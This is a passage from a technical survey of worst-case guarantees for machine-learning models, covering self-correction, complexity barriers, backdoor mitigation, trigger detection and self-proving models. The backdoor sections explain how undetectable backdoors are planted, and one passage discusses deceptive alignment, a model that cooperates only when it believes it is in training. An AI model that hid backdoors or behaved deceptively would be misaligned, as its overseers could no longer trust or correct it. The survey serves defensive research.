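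Known theorems turn this conversation into a written certificate of reasonable length, which the verifier can check with the help of a fixed table for each input length. Unsatisfiable formulas would then have short certificates, as satisfiable ones do, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy classifies questions by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. "Is there a y that passes this test?" is on the first level, and "Is there a y such that every z passes this test?" is on the second. Each further level adds one alternation. After a collapse to the third level, any question with a fixed number of alternations could be rewritten as a third-level question.

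Complexity theorists widely believe that the hierarchy does not collapse, but this assumption is unproved and stronger than P ≠ NP. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against such reductions but does not prove that none exist.

It still did not cover self-correctors whose queries depend more heavily on the input. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) extends the result to these self-correctors, provided they are non-adaptive. The paper places no other condition on the queries and requires only that the reduction work with any program whose error rate is at most some δ.

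A query is "heavy" if the reduction makes it far more often than uniform sampling would. For example, if there are four queries and δ is 1%, a query can be counted as heavy when it is more than 400 times as likely as under uniform sampling. Fewer than 1% of all inputs can then be heavy, so a program that answers "no" to all of them may still be within the permitted error rate. The reduction has to work with that program too, so the verifier can fill in "no" for the heavy queries itself. The remaining queries are spread so thinly that the verifier can hide one among many random formulas, and the prover can't single it out to answer falsely. The main difficulty is establishing which queries are heavy, because the verifier can't compute this and has to make the prover demonstrate it.

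The result also covers reductions from an NP-complete problem to any other problem in NP, under any distribution that an efficient program can sample. Inverting a one-way function on most inputs is one such problem, so non-adaptive reductions can't base cryptography on P ≠ NP alone unless the hierarchy collapses.

Hardness alone doesn't make a problem impossible to correct. Computing the permanent is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet it has a simple self-corrector because the permanent is a low-degree polynomial. Feigenbaum and Fortnow also give adaptive random self-reductions for problems that are complete for other counting classes, such as deciding whether a Boolean formula has an odd number of satisfying assignments. Their argument against NP-complete problems doesn't extend to these problems because it relies on every "yes" answer having a short certificate.

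For someone using a model to solve satisfiability problems, the barrier matters only when the model labels a formula unsatisfiable. If the model finds a satisfying assignment, anyone can check it. A self-corrector would have added a guarantee for answers of "unsatisfiable".

### Noisy linear equations

*Average-Case Complexity of Quantum Stabilizer Decoding* gives a much shorter impossibility proof for a problem that at first looks ideal for self-correction. The task is to find k unknown bits from n linear equations modulo 2, a few of which have the wrong right-hand side. In matrix form, the equations are y = As + e, where s holds the unknown bits and e has a 1 for each wrong equation.

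The unknowns s are easy to randomise, because adding At to y, for a random t, gives a problem with the unknowns s + t and the same errors. The matrix A is harder to randomise. The natural approach is to add up a random selection r of the equations, which gives a new equation with coefficients rᵀA. This new equation is wrong exactly when r selects an odd number of wrong equations, that is, when r·e = 1 modulo 2.

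Suppose the rule for choosing r makes the new coefficients uniformly random for every matrix A. If e is one of the columns of A, then r·e is one of the new coefficients, so it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The new equation is then right exactly half the time and contains no information about s. If the coefficients are only within statistical distance ε of uniform, the new equation is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε.

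The proof covers only selection rules that work for every matrix, and its counterexample is rather special. If e is a column of A, then y is an error-free right-hand side for a different s, so no method could have found the original s. Zvika Brakerski and colleagues exclude such matrices by assuming extra structure and obtain a reduction, but only to random equations with a very high error rate.

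For ordinary matrices, hiding the equations still weakens the signal. Suppose there are 1,000 equations in 100 unknowns, and 5% of them are wrong. Each selection has to combine well over a dozen equations for there to be at least as many possible selections as possible sets of coefficients. If it combines 20, the resulting equation is right only about 56% of the time. A program that solves random systems with 5% of the equations wrong would not help with a system where about 44% are wrong.

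### Reductions that use the program's own code

Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem applies to reductions that use the program only by calling it. In 2018 Shuichi Hirahara found a reduction that also relies on the program having a short description. His reduction concerns time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a typical random string needs a program nearly as long as itself.

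Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) state the resulting equivalence in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*. If an efficient program computes this complexity for most uniformly random strings and answers "don't know" for the rest, without ever being wrong, then another efficient program can estimate it for every string. The estimate is never much above the time-bounded complexity and never below the complexity without a time limit.

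A simplified version of the argument uses Goldreich–Levin to test whether a string x has a program shorter than k bits. It picks k random subsets of the bits of x, computes the parity of each, and concatenates the subsets and parities into a string w. If x has a program somewhat shorter than k bits, then w is compressible, because that program and the subsets determine all k parities. A uniformly random string of the same length is almost never compressible, so D behaves differently on w than on random strings.

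Conversely, if D behaves differently on strings like w, a decoder similar to Goldreich–Levin can rebuild x from D and about k further bits. Hence x has a program about as long as k bits plus the code of D. This last step makes the reduction "non-black-box". If D were an arbitrary oracle with no short description, the rebuilt program could be far too long to give a useful bound on the complexity of x.

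The same step limits what the method could do for a trained network. If D were a network with a billion 16-bit weights, it would take 16 billion bits to write down, and the argument would give no useful bound for strings shorter than that. The reduction doesn't contradict the barrier for NP-complete problems, because it doesn't require the complexity problem to be NP-complete. A proof that this kind of estimate is NP-hard would imply that NP is hard on average whenever it is hard in the worst case.

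Hirahara and Nanashima use the equivalence to show that if every problem in NP were easy on average, an efficient learner could learn any efficiently computable function from random samples, even if some of the labels were randomly flipped. The number of samples grows as (s + a)/ε², where it takes s bits to describe the function and a bits to describe the source of the inputs. With s = a = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that is about 20 million samples, ignoring constant factors. The formula for earlier methods, (s + a)³/ε⁸, gives about 10²⁶.

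They call these learners "worst-case" because they succeed for every function and every source of inputs. But the learned predictor may still be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, so this is not a worst-case guarantee in the sense used here. Most cryptographers also reject the assumption, because one-way functions could not exist if NP were easy on average.

### Lattices

The best-known worst-case to average-case reductions for problems in NP link two different problems. A lattice is the set of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors. In hundreds of dimensions, finding a short non-zero vector in a lattice seems very hard. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that a program for finding short vectors in random lattices of a certain kind can be used to find fairly short vectors in every lattice.

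The random problem is to find small whole-number weights, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of many given random vectors equal zero modulo q. To find short vectors in an arbitrary lattice, the reduction starts from long ones, which are easy to find. It picks random lattice points and shifts each by a random offset, just wide enough to hide the lattice. It then rounds the shifted points on a grid made from the current vectors, which gives nearly uniform vectors modulo q, and passes these to the program. Combining the chosen points using the small weights in the program's answer gives a shorter lattice vector. The reduction then repeats the process with the shorter vectors.

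Each round depends on the answers from the previous one, so the reduction is adaptive and Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem doesn't apply. A second reason it doesn't conflict with the barrier is that it finds vectors only within a certain factor of the shortest length. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that for such factors the yes-or-no version of the problem has short certificates for both answers, so it is unlikely to be NP-complete. Daniele Micciancio and Oded Regev later reduced the factor, but not enough to change this.

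The loss of precision also keeps this from being self-correction, because a program that is accurate on random lattices gives a weaker kind of answer on all the others.

In 2005 Regev gave a similar reduction, which needs a quantum computer, to a problem called learning with errors. It resembles the noisy equations above, except that the arithmetic is modulo a larger number q and every equation has a small error. This leaves more room for randomisation, because the sum of many small errors can still be small compared with q. Modulo 2, an equation is either right or wrong, and adding a few dozen can leave only noise.

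*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) extends Regev's reduction to neural networks. If quantum computers can't approximate certain lattice problems in the worst case, then no efficient learner can learn all small networks with two hidden layers from uniformly random inputs, even with error-free labels. The labels do contain enough information, since an exhaustive search could identify the right network from fairly few examples. A self-corrector can't help in such a case, because it needs a model that is accurate on average, and efficient training on random examples never produces one.

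*On the Hardness of Average-case k-SUM* (2020) extends the chain from lattices to the problem of finding k numbers in a list that add up to zero. It leaves open whether the problem's worst case reduces to its own average case. *Average-Case Hardness of Parity Problems* (2025) instead rewrites modified versions of such problems as low-degree polynomials over bits. For degree 10, its corrector makes about 1,000 calls to a program that can be wrong on at most one input in 8,192.

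*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two hypotheses on which some average-case hardness results rested. The hypotheses were that finding three numbers that sum to zero takes about n² steps and that finding all shortest paths in a network takes about n³ steps. The reductions used in those hardness results still hold.

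## Removing backdoors without finding them

A self-corrector works wherever a program's errors are, as long as they are rare under the query distribution. It could therefore defend against backdoors, which are errors an attacker has planted at chosen inputs. The usual defence is to look for the backdoor, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test.

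### Backdoors that no test can find

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it withheld from the company. But the company may have built the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, gets the loan approved. The company could then sell approvals without affecting the measured accuracy.

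In the 2022 definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's output flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only run the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds for algorithms that can also read all its weights.

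The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone can check a signature with a public key, but forging one is infeasible. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another, unimportant part as a possible signature, then makes the model check the signature and flip its output if it is valid. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. Finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ would require forging a signature, even for someone who has read the code. But the code reveals that the model checks signatures, so this backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense.

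The second construction is hard to detect even for someone who reads the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a network computes cosines of many random weighted sums of the input, and training adjusts only how the network combines them. The attacker runs the training algorithm as specified but tampers with its random numbers. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a period, which reverses its sign and flips the network's output. By a worst-case to average-case reduction, a test that could tell these weights from honest ones could be used to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the secret vector by subtracting one from the other.

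Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one additional layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged whatever the training objective. Averaging the model's outputs over small random changes to the input helps only if the attacker's change is smaller than the random ones.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the second construction into working code. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a 2024 construction extends white-box backdoors to a class of deeper networks and to language models. The 2024 construction relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two with the same behaviour. This obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use.

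An attacker who can only supply mislabelled training data can't hide a backdoor in this way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if training on a set of labelled examples makes a model respond to a secret rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

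The argument doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be very hard to obtain.

### What counts as removal

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. One example comes from differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding random noise to published statistics. *GPM* (2025) describes noise that no efficient test can distinguish from Gaussian noise, but that lets someone who knows a secret direction undo the protection. The proposed remedy keeps the length of each noise vector and replaces its direction with a uniformly random one. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so this does no harm if the noise was truly Gaussian, and it destroys any pattern tied to a secret direction.

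Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same idea to models in their 2024 paper. They define a mitigator as an efficient procedure that can call the suspect model and draw labelled random examples. A global mitigator returns a complete clean model, while a local mitigator receives one input and returns one answer. Either has to use fewer resources than training a new model, since the defender could otherwise discard the suspect model and start again.

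Their definition of security compares the mitigator's output with a canonical distribution of clean models, such as the distribution that honest training would produce. The canonical distribution may depend on the ground truth and the distribution of inputs, but not on the suspect model. A mitigator is secure if its output follows the canonical distribution almost exactly for every suspect model with an error rate of at most some ε₀. The attacker's choice among sufficiently accurate models then has almost no effect on the result.

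The strictest version measures closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For models that return real numbers, a weaker version requires only that the answer at every input be within some δ of the canonical answer, except with negligible probability.

Neither version gives a worst-case guarantee of matching the ground truth. Suppose the ground truth follows a linear rule on 99% of inputs but not on the other 1%. The linear rule may then be the canonical model, in which case a secure mitigator returns the rule's wrong values on that 1%. An attacker can no longer choose where the errors are, but can still search for inputs on which the canonical model is wrong. Either version gives a worst-case guarantee about the ground truth only when the canonical model is right everywhere.

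The defender needs the suspect model to be accurate on average, which can be tested with labelled random examples, and the ground truth to have the structure that the mitigator uses. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat the second condition as their only security assumption, reasoning that an attacker may control the model but not the facts it is supposed to predict.

### Functions with a few large Fourier coefficients

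The global mitigator works for functions of n bits under the uniform distribution. It requires every Fourier coefficient of the ground truth to be either zero or at least τ in size. For example, τ = 1/2 for the function that returns 1 only when two bits are both 1.

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model to list every parity whose coefficient is at least 2τ/3 in size, and none below τ/2.
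2. Keep the list, but discard the model and its coefficients.
3. Estimate the coefficient of each listed parity from new labelled examples.
4. Return the sum of the listed parities, weighted by these estimates. For a yes-or-no function, return only the sign of the sum.

If the model is accurate enough, each of its coefficients is within τ/3 of the true one. A true coefficient of size τ or more therefore has size at least 2τ/3 in the model, and a true coefficient of zero has size at most τ/3. The list is therefore the same for every sufficiently accurate model, however the attacker arranged its errors. Everything else in the output comes from the new examples. This gives security in the strict, total variation sense.

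For yes-or-no functions, the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)². This limit is stricter for functions of higher degree, where the degree is the largest number of bits in any parity with a non-zero coefficient. Functions that depend on only d bits have degree at most d, as do decision trees of depth d. Every coefficient of a yes-or-no function of degree d is a multiple of 2^(1−d), so at degree 3, τ is 1/4 and the model may be wrong on about 4 inputs in 10,000. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues emphasise functions of degree log₂ n, for which τ = 2/n. With n = 1,000, the degree is about 10 and the permitted error rate is about 3 in 100 million. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would take more than 100 million labelled examples with no errors.

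This bound seems stricter than necessary. The proof uses squared errors, but yes-or-no functions allow a more direct calculation. If outputs are written as +1 and −1, each disagreement changes the output by 2. A model that disagrees with the true function on a share η of inputs therefore has coefficients that are off by at most 2η. An error rate of τ/12 against the labels then keeps every coefficient within τ/3 of its true value, even if the labels differ from the function as often as the model differs from the labels. This error rate is about 2% at degree 3 and 1.7 in 10,000 at degree 10. At degree 10 it can't be relaxed much using the model alone, because two different functions of that degree may differ on only one input in 1,024.

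Even with the looser bound, the mitigator is most useful for functions where the extremely accurate model it requires is hardest to get. A function of degree 3 on 1,000 bits has about 167 million possible coefficients. Around 3,100 correctly labelled random inputs are enough to estimate all of them to within 1/8, and rounding each estimate to the nearest multiple of 1/4 recovers the function exactly. This takes about half a trillion simple operations, which a computer can do in minutes, so there is little need for a suspect model. A function of degree 10 has about 3 × 10²³ possible coefficients, too many to estimate one by one, and computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn all functions of log₂ n bits from random examples. Here the mitigator saves a lot of computation, but only for someone who already has such a model.

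### Linear functions on a convex set

The two local mitigators for linear functions work with real numbers. Inputs are drawn uniformly from a bounded convex set in n dimensions, where convex means that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. The ground truth is close to a linear function h, which may include a constant term. The attacker chooses the input x* for which the defender wants an answer.

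The classical corrector would pick a random u from the set and add the model's answers at u and x* − u. With real numbers, the second query isn't uniformly random and may fall outside the set. For example, if the set is a ten-dimensional cube whose coordinates run from 0 to 1, and x* is its centre, then x* − u lies in the cube only when every coordinate of u is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/1,024. The model's accuracy on the cube doesn't guarantee correct answers outside it. Modular arithmetic avoids this problem because sums wrap around.

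Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two points that lie on a line with x*, each of them uniform over the whole set. They draw the first point, x, uniformly. The ray from x* through x leaves the set at some distance t, and the second point, x′, lies on that ray at a random distance r′ from x*, with probability density

nr′ⁿ⁻¹ / tⁿ, for r′ between 0 and t.

The density used to choose x′ along the ray should grow as r′ⁿ⁻¹, because the volume at a given distance from x* does. A uniform choice would place too many queries near x*. In a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 1, half of the volume lies more than 0.9993 from the centre. If x* were the centre, uniform distances would put half of the queries within 0.5 of it, a region that contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume. An attacker could corrupt that whole region without measurably changing the model's accuracy.

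Along the ray, h is a straight-line function of distance, so its values at x and x′ determine its value at x*. If x is at distance r, the estimate is

(1 − λ) f(x) + λ f(x′), where λ = r / (r − r′)

and f is the suspect model. The mitigator repeats this with new points, discards rounds in which λ is larger than 4n in size, and returns the median of the remaining estimates. The median stays close to h(x*) as long as clearly more than half of these estimates do.

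This extrapolation is very sensitive to small errors. In 1,000 dimensions, x and x′ might be at distances 0.999 and 0.998. Then λ = 999, and the estimate is −998 f(x) + 999 f(x′). An error of 0.001 in either answer changes the estimate by about 1.

For the mitigator's answer to be within δ of the canonical one, the theorem requires the model's answer to be within δ/(20n) of the label on at least 99% of inputs. The model may be arbitrarily wrong on the rest. With n = 1,000 and δ = 1, the tolerance is 0.00005. The linear function must fit the labels equally well.

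With the proof's settings, 6,400 rounds (at most 12,800 calls) reduce the chance of failure to below one in 100 million for any n. The mitigator needs no labelled examples, but confirming that the model is precise on 99% of inputs takes about 300. Fitting a linear function of 1,000 variables directly takes 1,001 exact labels. With 100,000 variables, direct fitting takes 100,001 labels and the check still takes about 300, but the model must then be 2 million times as precise as the output.

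The attacker can still use small systematic inaccuracies in the model to push the answer anywhere within the permitted margin of δ. This may matter little for a temperature forecast, but a small bias that always favours one side could matter a great deal for prices.

The second linear mitigator removes this bias, assuming that the noise in the true labels is symmetric about zero, has thin tails and doesn't depend on the input. It compares the model's answers with labelled examples to measure the errors the attacker introduced, multiplies them by the factor that extrapolation would apply, and subtracts them from estimates made with other examples. The remaining errors are symmetric, so on average the answer equals h(x*).

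The procedure combines the estimates by taking the median of each of several batches and averaging the medians. The more common method of averaging each batch and taking the median of the averages fails here. If a third of the estimates can be arbitrarily bad, more than half of the batches will usually contain a bad estimate, even with only two estimates per batch, and one bad estimate is enough to ruin a batch's average.

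The second mitigator is also supposed to lose less precision. Given about √n × ln n labelled examples and a model accurate to within δ/n, it produces answers accurate to within δ/n^(1/10) when n is "large enough". By the paper's formula, n must exceed about 10⁵¹, so in practice the mitigator's advantage is that it avoids bias.

### Polynomials over the real numbers

For a polynomial of total degree d, the mitigator uses Lipton's corrector, but it picks the d + 1 points on a ray from x* so that each is uniform over the set. It returns the median result over many rounds. The method works when at most 1/(20d) of the answers are badly wrong, which is 2.5% for quadratics.

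A quadratic in 1,000 variables has 501,501 coefficients, so learning one from scratch can take that many labels. The mitigator uses none, and about 12,000 calls are enough for a failure probability of a few in a billion. But the loss of precision is now enormous. The proof requires the model's usual inaccuracy to be smaller than the permitted output error by a factor of

4 × (80nd²)ᵈ.

The factor is about 4 × 10¹¹ for quadratics in 1,000 variables and about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ for cubics. The cubic factor is too large for the roughly 16 significant digits of double-precision arithmetic.

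Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare two polynomials on the unit ball, the constant 0 and (1 − |x|²) raised to the power d/2, where |x| is the distance from the centre and d is even. They differ by 1 at the centre, but nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, where both are close to 0. For d = 2 and n = 1,000, they differ by less than 0.032 on all but about one in ten million points. If a model always returns 0, its answers are no help in telling which polynomial is correct, and any answer at the centre is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Precision must therefore get worse by a factor of at least 16 here, and the unavoidable factor grows exponentially with the degree. The gap between 16 and 4 × 10¹¹ leaves room for a much better method, or at least a sharper proof.

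Polynomials over a finite field don't have this problem because their values are either exactly right or wrong, which leaves no small inaccuracies for the fitting step to magnify.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

The 2022 result rules out inspecting a model to decide whether it has a backdoor. It may still be possible to recognise a trigger once someone submits it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender.

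1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker picks another function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a new random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

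The defender sees the full description of the function but has no labels from the true f. The trigger x* must be chosen at random for the defense to work. Suppose the class consists of functions that equal 1 at a single input. If the attacker saw x* first, f could be the function that equals 1 at x*, and f* could equal 1 at some other random input. The defender would then see the same kind of function and input with or without a backdoor.

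In *Oblivious Defense*, by contrast, the attacker chooses the input but not the distribution, which is set by nature. The defender sees only the model's answers but can draw true labels, and aims for the canonical answer rather than the original one.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always succeed if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The defender draws a random sample, labels it with the suspect function, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the function's value at the given input. The defender repeats this with new samples and reports a trigger if most predictions differ from the suspect function's value there.

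Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that it has at most a one in five chance of including any input where f and f* differ. For a class with VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in 10 million, each sample has about 2 million inputs, and the proof bounds the defender's failure rate at about 0.15%.

The limit of 1/d comes from an attacker who concentrates the distribution on d inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The attacker labels them at random and then flips the trigger's label. The other labels carry no information about the trigger's original label, so the defender can only guess it. A large neural network can have a VC dimension at least comparable to its number of weights, so for a billion weights the bound is useful only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

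The optimal prediction method takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class under every distribution, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so the class can also be defended efficiently.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function. To create f*, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about its value there. The attacker then writes the opposite of the true value at x* into the program, so that f* differs from the original function only at x*, and obfuscates the result. Since the true value at x* looks like a random bit to anyone with only the punctured key, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guess whether the program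 contains that value or its opposite.

Defence can also be much easier than learning. To evaluate a decision tree, one follows a path of yes-or-no questions, each about a single input bit, to a final node, or leaf. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A backdoored tree and the original disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. If those leaves are at depths k and k′, such inputs make up at least 2^−(k+k′) of all inputs. If the trees may disagree on at most one input in a trillion, k + k′ must be at least 40, so at least one of the leaves is at depth 20 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches such a depth less than 0.1% of the time. The defender therefore evaluates the tree once and reports a trigger if the input reaches a leaf that deep.

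Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. They study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it sees signs that it is in training. Here f would be a cooperative model, f* the deceptive one, and x* an input on which f* stops cooperating. The analogy fails for the random trigger, since a deceptive model's triggers need not be random. They find defences based on learning unsatisfying here because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They consider mechanistic defences more promising but have few examples.

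### When correction and detection differ

In that game, detecting a trigger and correcting the answer are the same task when there are only two possible outputs. A defender who recognises a trigger can flip the model's answer, and one who can compute f(x*) can detect a trigger by comparing f(x*) with the model's answer. With an imperfect model, a disagreement between the mitigator and the model doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because the model may have made an ordinary mistake.

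When a question has many acceptable answers, two answers may differ and both be right, and knowing that an answer is bad doesn't provide a good one. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares defences for both kinds of task. Its attackers choose the inputs to an honestly trained model rather than plant a backdoor. A defence succeeds if the model answers most of the attacker's questions correctly or the defender can tell those questions from natural ones.

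For classification, they show that every task learnable within a certain budget falls into at least one of two categories. In the first, an attacker with a computing budget of about S can fool every defender whose budget is well below √S. In the second, a defender with a budget of about S can publish a model that withstands every attacker whose budget is well below √S.

They construct a task with many valid answers that fits neither category when the gap between the budgets is slightly less than quadratic. Under several cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does about √S steps of additional computation after seeing the questions can withstand attackers with budgets of about S. But no defender with a training budget of about S can publish a fixed model that takes little compute to run and withstands even much weaker attackers. The task is artificial, so the result shows only that such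 a gap between the two kinds of defender can exist. A local mitigator also computes after the input arrives, but it does so by making new calls to the same model.

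## Models that prove their answers

Self-correctors and mitigators replace a wrong answer with a better one. Another way to get a guarantee for every input is to reject wrong answers without replacing them. This requires no assumption about how often the model is right, so it works even if an attacker built the model. However, some inputs may never get an answer.

### Program checking

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced program checkers a year before Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-correctors. A checker for a function f receives an input x and black-box access to a program P. It must meet two conditions, with high probability over its own coin tosses:

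- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P(x).
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker reports that P is faulty.

If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict.

Blum and Kannan's best-known example is deciding whether two networks are the same up to a renaming of their nodes. Suppose P returns "different" for networks G and H. The checker picks one of them by coin toss, renames its nodes at random, and calls P to compare the result with G. If G and H differ, a correct program returns "same" exactly when the coin picked G. If they are the same, the renamed network carries no information about the coin toss, so P's answer is consistent with the toss only half the time. With twenty rounds, the checker misses a wrong "different" only about once in a million times. If P returns "same", the checker uses further calls to P to find a renaming that turns G into H,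 which it can then verify directly.

This argument does not depend on P's error rate. But the checker has to rerun P on modified inputs, and *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that checking may therefore take longer than the original computation. Any function with both a self-tester and a self-corrector also has a checker, which tests P, computes the corrected value at x, and compares it with P(x).

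### Interactive proofs

A checker can only ask the program for values of f. In an interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a prover may send any kind of message in support of its answer. An efficient algorithm called the verifier, V, sends queries, reads the replies, and accepts or rejects. Amit and colleagues use a version with these two guarantees:

- Completeness: some honest prover can always get V to accept the right answer, on every input.
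- Soundness: on every input, no prover can get V to accept a wrong answer with probability above s, the soundness error. This holds even for provers with unlimited computing power that know V's code.

Their example is the greatest common divisor. Suppose a prover claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and sends the coefficients 1 and −1 as proof. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

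A false claim always fails one of these checks. For example, an answer of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. An answer of 1 divides both 212 and 159, but every sum of multiples of those numbers is a multiple of 53, so no whole-number coefficients give 1. The soundness error is therefore zero, and the proof takes a single message. The verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

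Interaction makes far more problems provable. Every problem solvable with polynomial memory has an interactive proof, however long the computation takes. *iSMC* (2026) uses this fact in a tool that checks whether a system meets a stated requirement. Interactive proofs can also show that a logical formula is unsatisfiable, a task for which a non-adaptive self-corrector is unlikely to exist. However, the known proof system for this task needs a prover that can count satisfying assignments, which complexity theorists believe is much harder than deciding whether any exist.

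### Self-Proving models

Completeness promises only that an honest prover exists. A trained model will usually fall short of it on some inputs. Amit and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, therefore measure how often a model succeeds. They define its Verifiability as

Pr over x, the model and V's coins [ V accepts the model's answer to x ],

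where x comes from a stated distribution. The model first gives an answer and then responds to the verifier's queries about it. A model is β-Self-Proving if its Verifiability is at least β.

Verifiability is an average over inputs that can change with the model and the input distribution. Soundness is a worst-case guarantee about the verifier, and it holds for every model. A model with Verifiability β answers correctly on at least a β − s fraction of inputs, because V accepts wrong answers with probability at most s. High accuracy doesn't imply high Verifiability, since a model can give right answers without being able to prove them.

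### Two ways to train a prover

Transcript Learning trains a model on transcripts in which an honest prover gives the right answer and convinces the verifier. The model learns to produce the prover's side of each exchange, one token (a short unit of text) at a time. Training increases the "agreement", the probability that the model reproduces the honest prover's messages exactly. Since the verifier accepts every one of these transcripts, Verifiability is at least as high as the agreement.

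If the honest prover is efficient, a trainer can get the transcripts by running it on random inputs. Otherwise, the trainer may be able to start with a proof and work backwards to an input. For example, suppose a model must give the factors of p − 1 for a large prime p, which are generally hard to find. The trainer can choose the factors first, say 2, 3 and 7, multiply them to get 42, add 1, and check whether 43 is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns of this construction instead of a general skill.

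They prove that Transcript Learning succeeds under three assumptions:

- The agreement is a concave function of the model's parameters, so training can't get stuck at a local peak.
- The logarithms of the model's token probabilities change at a rate of at most L as the parameters change.
- Some setting of the parameters, at distance at most B from zero, reaches an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.

If the prover sends at most C tokens, 4C²B²L²/ε² transcripts are enough for an expected Verifiability of at least 1 − ε. Halving the maximum proof length cuts this bound to a quarter.

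Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity doesn't hold in general for deep networks. Assuming it also makes the bound enormous for a model that starts by guessing. A concave function that rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within a distance B must have an initial slope of at least about 1/B. That slope is at most C × L times the initial agreement, so C × B × L must be at least about one divided by that agreement. In the paper's encoding, the answer 53 and its two coefficients take nine tokens from a vocabulary of about 210. Random guessing would produce them about once in 8 × 10²⁰ attempts, so with ε = 10% the theorem would require more than 10⁴⁴ transcripts. The experiments needed only about 100 million, so the theorem doesn't explain why training worked.

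Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no transcripts. The model answers random inputs and responds to a simulated verifier. If the verifier accepts, training makes the model's whole response more likely. On average, each step follows the gradient of Verifiability. But a model that never convinces the verifier gets nothing to learn from, so Amit and colleagues first use Transcript Learning to get a model that sometimes succeeds. They do not prove that the method converges.

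Closely related methods are now common for large language models. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training against automatically checkable outcomes as the dominant method after a model's initial training. Such training doesn't by itself guarantee users a correct answer, because the reward often comes from comparing the model's answer with a stored correct one, which isn't available for new questions.

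### What a small transformer learned

Amit and colleagues trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. They drew the numbers from a log-uniform distribution, which gives the range from 10 to 100 the same weight as the range from 100 to 1,000. They tested each model on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training method | Right answers | Answers proved |
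|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
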